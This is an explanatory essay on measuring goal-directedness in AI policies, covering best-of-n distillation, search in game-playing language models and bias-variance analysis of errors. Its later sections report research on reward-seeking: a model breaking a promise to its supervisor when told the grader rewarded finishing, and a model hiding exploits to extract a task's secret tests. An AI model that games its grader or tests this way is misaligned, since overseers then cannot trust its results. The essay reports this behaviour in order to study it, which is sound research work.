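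In best-of-n sampling, which *Faster WIND* (2024) calls a simple but strong baseline, a language model writes n independent answers to a prompt and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. A reward model is usually a network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. This is explicit optimization, and it leaves the language model unchanged, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. It also takes a lot of computation, since the model writes n answers for each one the user sees. Developers can avoid that extra computation by training the model on the winning answers, or directly on the reward, so that its first answer is about as good.

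A short calculation shows how far such training has to move the model. Let u be the rank of an answer among everything the original model might write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single answer is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has rank u with density n uⁿ⁻¹. If no two answers tie, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, so

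KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats. Ties make the true divergence smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. *BOND* (2024) derives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given answer, including when answers tie. Suppose a model solves a problem 20 percent of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Choosing the best of 16 multiplies the probability of each right answer by 4.86, which raises the success rate to 97 percent at a divergence of 1.44 nats.

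The bound doesn't depend on what the reward model rewards. A reward model that scored answers by their number of commas would move the policy just as far, as long as no answers tied. The distance therefore reflects how much selection went into the policy but doesn't show what was selected for.

Best-of-16 can't find a right answer that the original model never writes, much as AlphaZero's search can miss moves that its network overlooks. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of distillation makes a model only as good as best-of-n of the model it started from, but that developers can repeat the process to go further. With perfect distillation and no ties, the best of 16 answers from the new model would be as good as the best of 256 from the old one. Each round of distillation would close the gap, and sampling 16 answers from the new model would reopen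 it, as in expert iteration.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a variant that doesn't always return the top answer, with a temperature setting that controls how strongly it favours high rewards. As n grows, its output distribution approaches the soft-optimal policy with the original model as its prior, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its scaled reward. The bound on the remaining error halves when n doubles. A tester who wants the KL form of the gap can therefore use this method as a reference with bounded search error, at least when the reward model's scores define a good answer.

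Distilling the best answers can also discard something useful. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) trained the small model Gemma 2B on answers to competition mathematics problems. One version learned from the best of 16 answers, and others learned from all 16, a sample weighted by score, or the majority answer. All of them beat the original model when testers took the best of n answers, but none did as well as a model trained for this procedure. Because the testers still selected among several answers, these results don't measure how much performance is lost when a model answers only once.

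*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* explains why the specialized training helps. A model that gets n attempts needs only one good answer, so it learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones. That would probably widen the gap between its single answers and its best of n. A tester who read a wide gap as a lack of goal-directedness would then give the model a lower score for variety that helps it meet the objective in actual use.

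### Search around the model and search in its text

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) measured what search adds to a language model in games, where the objective is clear. They trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on text records of positions from chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. Given a position, the model lists the legal moves with an estimate of the chance of winning after each, then names the best one.

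The external search was an AlphaZero-style tree search that used this model to estimate the values. Except in Hex, the model also worked out the legal moves and the position after each one, so the search needed no game program. The table shows how many Elo points the model gained from the search.

| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 | 99 | 244 | 171 |
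| 250 | 175 | 154 | 330 | 289 |
| 500 | 225 | 228 | 347 | 335 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 283 | 401 | not tested |
| 2,000 | 340 | 324 | not tested | not tested |

In chess, the model without search would score about 12 percent against the model with search at 2,000 simulations, and the gap was still growing at that point. The figures for Connect Four and Hex may be somewhat too high, because in those games the model without search ranked moves by their most likely value, while the search used the average value. In chess, this difference alone accounted for 50 points.

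The newer model's gap is about the same in Chess960 as in chess, whereas the network that Mészáros and colleagues tested fell much further behind in Chess960. But the newer model's training included Chess960 positions, so the comparison doesn't show that it reasons where the older one relied on habit.

Schultz and colleagues also provide evidence on why Ruoss and colleagues' network drifted in won positions. They added the engine's chosen move to the training data, which teaches the model to break ties between winning moves, and report that the model then finished its games reliably. A version whose additional training data left out the quickest wins sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly when winning. Much of the drifting therefore seems to come from the labels rather than the lack of search.

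That second version performed internal search by writing the search out as text. It was trained on search trees in a fixed format. The model listed the most promising moves, wrote the position after each, evaluated the replies and carried the results back to the start, in one continuous output. It played better when the prompt asked for a larger tree, and the tree had the requested shape in 99.6 percent of 5,980 positions. In one example, the model first gave the highest value to a move to d6. After following its top three moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

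This model is an amortized policy in the sense that a trained function produces every word, but it has learned to reproduce the search procedure as well as the answer. A tester can measure a gap within this single model by comparing its first ranking with its final choice, much as researchers did by giving the Sokoban network time to think. The written search is also better evidence of planning than the noughts and crosses plan that got the board wrong. When Schultz and colleagues tested the underlying model, it wrote the position after a move correctly almost every time on chess puzzles and in 99.6 percent of cases on randomly generated boards.

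### Comparing a model with its own abilities

Most tasks have no program like Stockfish to serve as a reference. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, uses the model's own abilities instead. It defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measures it as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

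where R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the best result that anyone with the model's abilities could achieve. A score of 1 means that the model made full use of what it can do.

The difficult part is estimating R_c. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing from up to five. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent, but the model could take any number of measurements. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block, and Everitt and colleagues recorded its errors. In thousands of simulations, they then added errors of the same kind to the true heights and picked the two blocks that looked tallest. R_c was the average height of the resulting towers.

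With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the tallest pair is 17.5. If a model builds towers of 16.8 centimetres on average, and its measuring skill would allow 17.4, its score is 1.8/2.4, or 0.75. An ordinary gap against a perfect builder would be 0.7 centimetres, of which 0.1 comes from limited skill and 0.6 from not fully using that skill.

In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build those towers while random errors and irrelevant text interrupted them, or do all of this with blocks they first had to measure. The eight models came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests took place in March and April 2025, so the scores don't describe current models.

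Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given pair of towers, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The models ranked similarly across the tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about them.

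This approach solves the competence part of the weak agent's problem. An agent that measures badly but does its best scores 1, even though its gap against a strong solver could be large. The approach also improves on shrinking the reference optimizer's budget until the optimizer matches the policy, because the allowance for weakness comes from separate tests and a tester can't simply adjust it to fit the behaviour.

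But the separate tests have to bring out a model's full ability. If a model measured each block only once even when measuring was its whole task, the tester would conclude that it measures badly and would score it as fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. The task must also divide into parts that a tester can examine separately, which is hard to arrange for a chess network that rates a move in a single pass.

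The score measures pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so it does not identify the model's own goal. Developers may have trained the model to keep its output short or finish quickly, and a model that skips measurements could be consistently pursuing one of those aims. Irrelevant features of a task can also draw a model away from the stated goal. Arghal and colleagues found that their agent coped with changes to its environment that left the difficulty the same, but reacted to irrelevant cues that looked like goals.

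Language models make one kind of test easier, because the tester can state a change of goal in words. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The model built better towers when encouraged and worse ones when discouraged, although even with encouragement it stayed well below what its abilities allowed. The discouraging prompt resembles feeding the rat before offering it the lever. The worse towers suggest that some of the model's effort depended on whether the result mattered, but the model may also have learned from human writing what a reluctant answer looks like.

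### Consistent and scattered errors

Two models can have the same gap for very different reasons. Suppose that the right answer to a question is 10. One model always says 12, and another says 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first is wrong in the same way every time and the second is right on average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these cases with a standard formula:

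error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. They measure incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They argue that a model with a wrong goal should make mostly consistent errors, while a "hot mess" makes errors that serve no goal.

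The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Among answers to the same question, the longer ones were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate, so the extra time that hard questions take doesn't fully explain the trend. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

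Hägele and colleagues amortized an optimizer directly in one experiment. A hand-written program took steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, and transformers of various sizes learned to predict its next step from its current position. The transformers then followed their own predictions. Larger transformers got closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining gap. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps. The size of the gap alone could not have shown this, because a policy that headed steadily for a slightly wrong point might fall equally short.

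The measure works less well for deterministic policies. A chess network that always plays its top-rated move has no variance on a repeated position, so all its errors there count as bias, even if they have no common aim. A table of randomly chosen moves, one for each position, would also be perfectly consistent by this standard. To find a pattern in such errors, a tester has to compare different positions. Consistent errors may also come from a false fact the model has learned rather than from a goal.

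Hägele and colleagues expect future failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They believe the objectives in their own tasks were well specified. They worry that if developers train models on a badly specified objective, errors due to that objective would come to dominate as the models get better at pursuing it.

### Pleasing the grader

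This problem arises in language models when an automatic grader scores their answers in training. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of model act alike, and the amortization gap is small whichever objective it is measured against.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to tell the two apart:

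1. Generate thousands of documents, such as memos, articles and transcripts, about a fictional world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as users or the company's leaders, prefers the opposite.
2. Train one copy of the model on those documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks.
4. Measure how much their behaviour differs, and whose preference it follows.

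Telling the models what only one authority wanted had not worked, because they tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers checked the contrasting version on three models, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, users or the company's leaders. In short Python tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

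These results can be restated as action disagreement. Averaged over the two sets of documents, the late version's choices differed from the grader's stated preference 11 percent of the time and from the leaders' preference 89 percent of the time. The early version's choices differed from them 42 and 58 percent of the time, respectively. So the gap can separate the two objectives once they conflict, but measuring it doesn't create the conflict. In CoinRun, researchers created the conflict by moving the coin, while Højmark and colleagues did so by changing only what the model had learned about the reward.

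Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they contained so much about honesty, so the difference between the copies is more informative than either rate alone. The method can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect, so this kind of training evidently doesn't make every model seek reward.

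Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures responsible. An amortization gap describes a policy at one moment, but a theory of this kind might show which change in training would have produced a different gap.

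*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, gives a formula for how training reinforces a behaviour. A behaviour that appears in a fraction π of the model's attempts, and scores better than average by an amount A, gains weight in proportion to π × A with each batch. A behaviour found in 20 percent of attempts with an advantage of 0.1 therefore grows as fast as one found in 2 percent with an advantage of 1. The predictions of a related equation for the reward, with its constant fitted to a single run, correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. Under the formula, if honest work and grader-pleasing earn the same reward, whichever is more common at the start gains weight faster.

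*Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a mathematical toy model, that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is rare at first. A plausible reason is that working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, while a specialized habit helps in only a few. This would complicate using the amortization gap to measure goal-directedness, because varied training also tends to keep the gap small under new conditions. A policy could then pass tests under new conditions because it had learned to look for whatever was being scored.

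### Objectives outside games

Most requests to language models have no agreed objective and no trustworthy reference optimizer. Schultz and colleagues say that how to design good value functions for general conversation is an open question. Hägele and colleagues relied mainly on tasks with checkable answers, because bias is defined only relative to a target. When they asked the models open-ended questions, for example about being disconnected, they could measure how much the answers varied but not how far they were from a correct one.

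A reward model can serve as the objective, but then a small gap shows only that the policy gives answers the reward model scores highly. The reference is also a problem, because best-of-n sampling and longer reasoning both share the blind spots of the model that produces the answers.

A computer can score a program by running tests on it, but a model can pass the tests without writing a program that works. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. A model that passes tests in this way has a small gap if the objective is to pass them, but possibly a large one if the objective is to write a working program.
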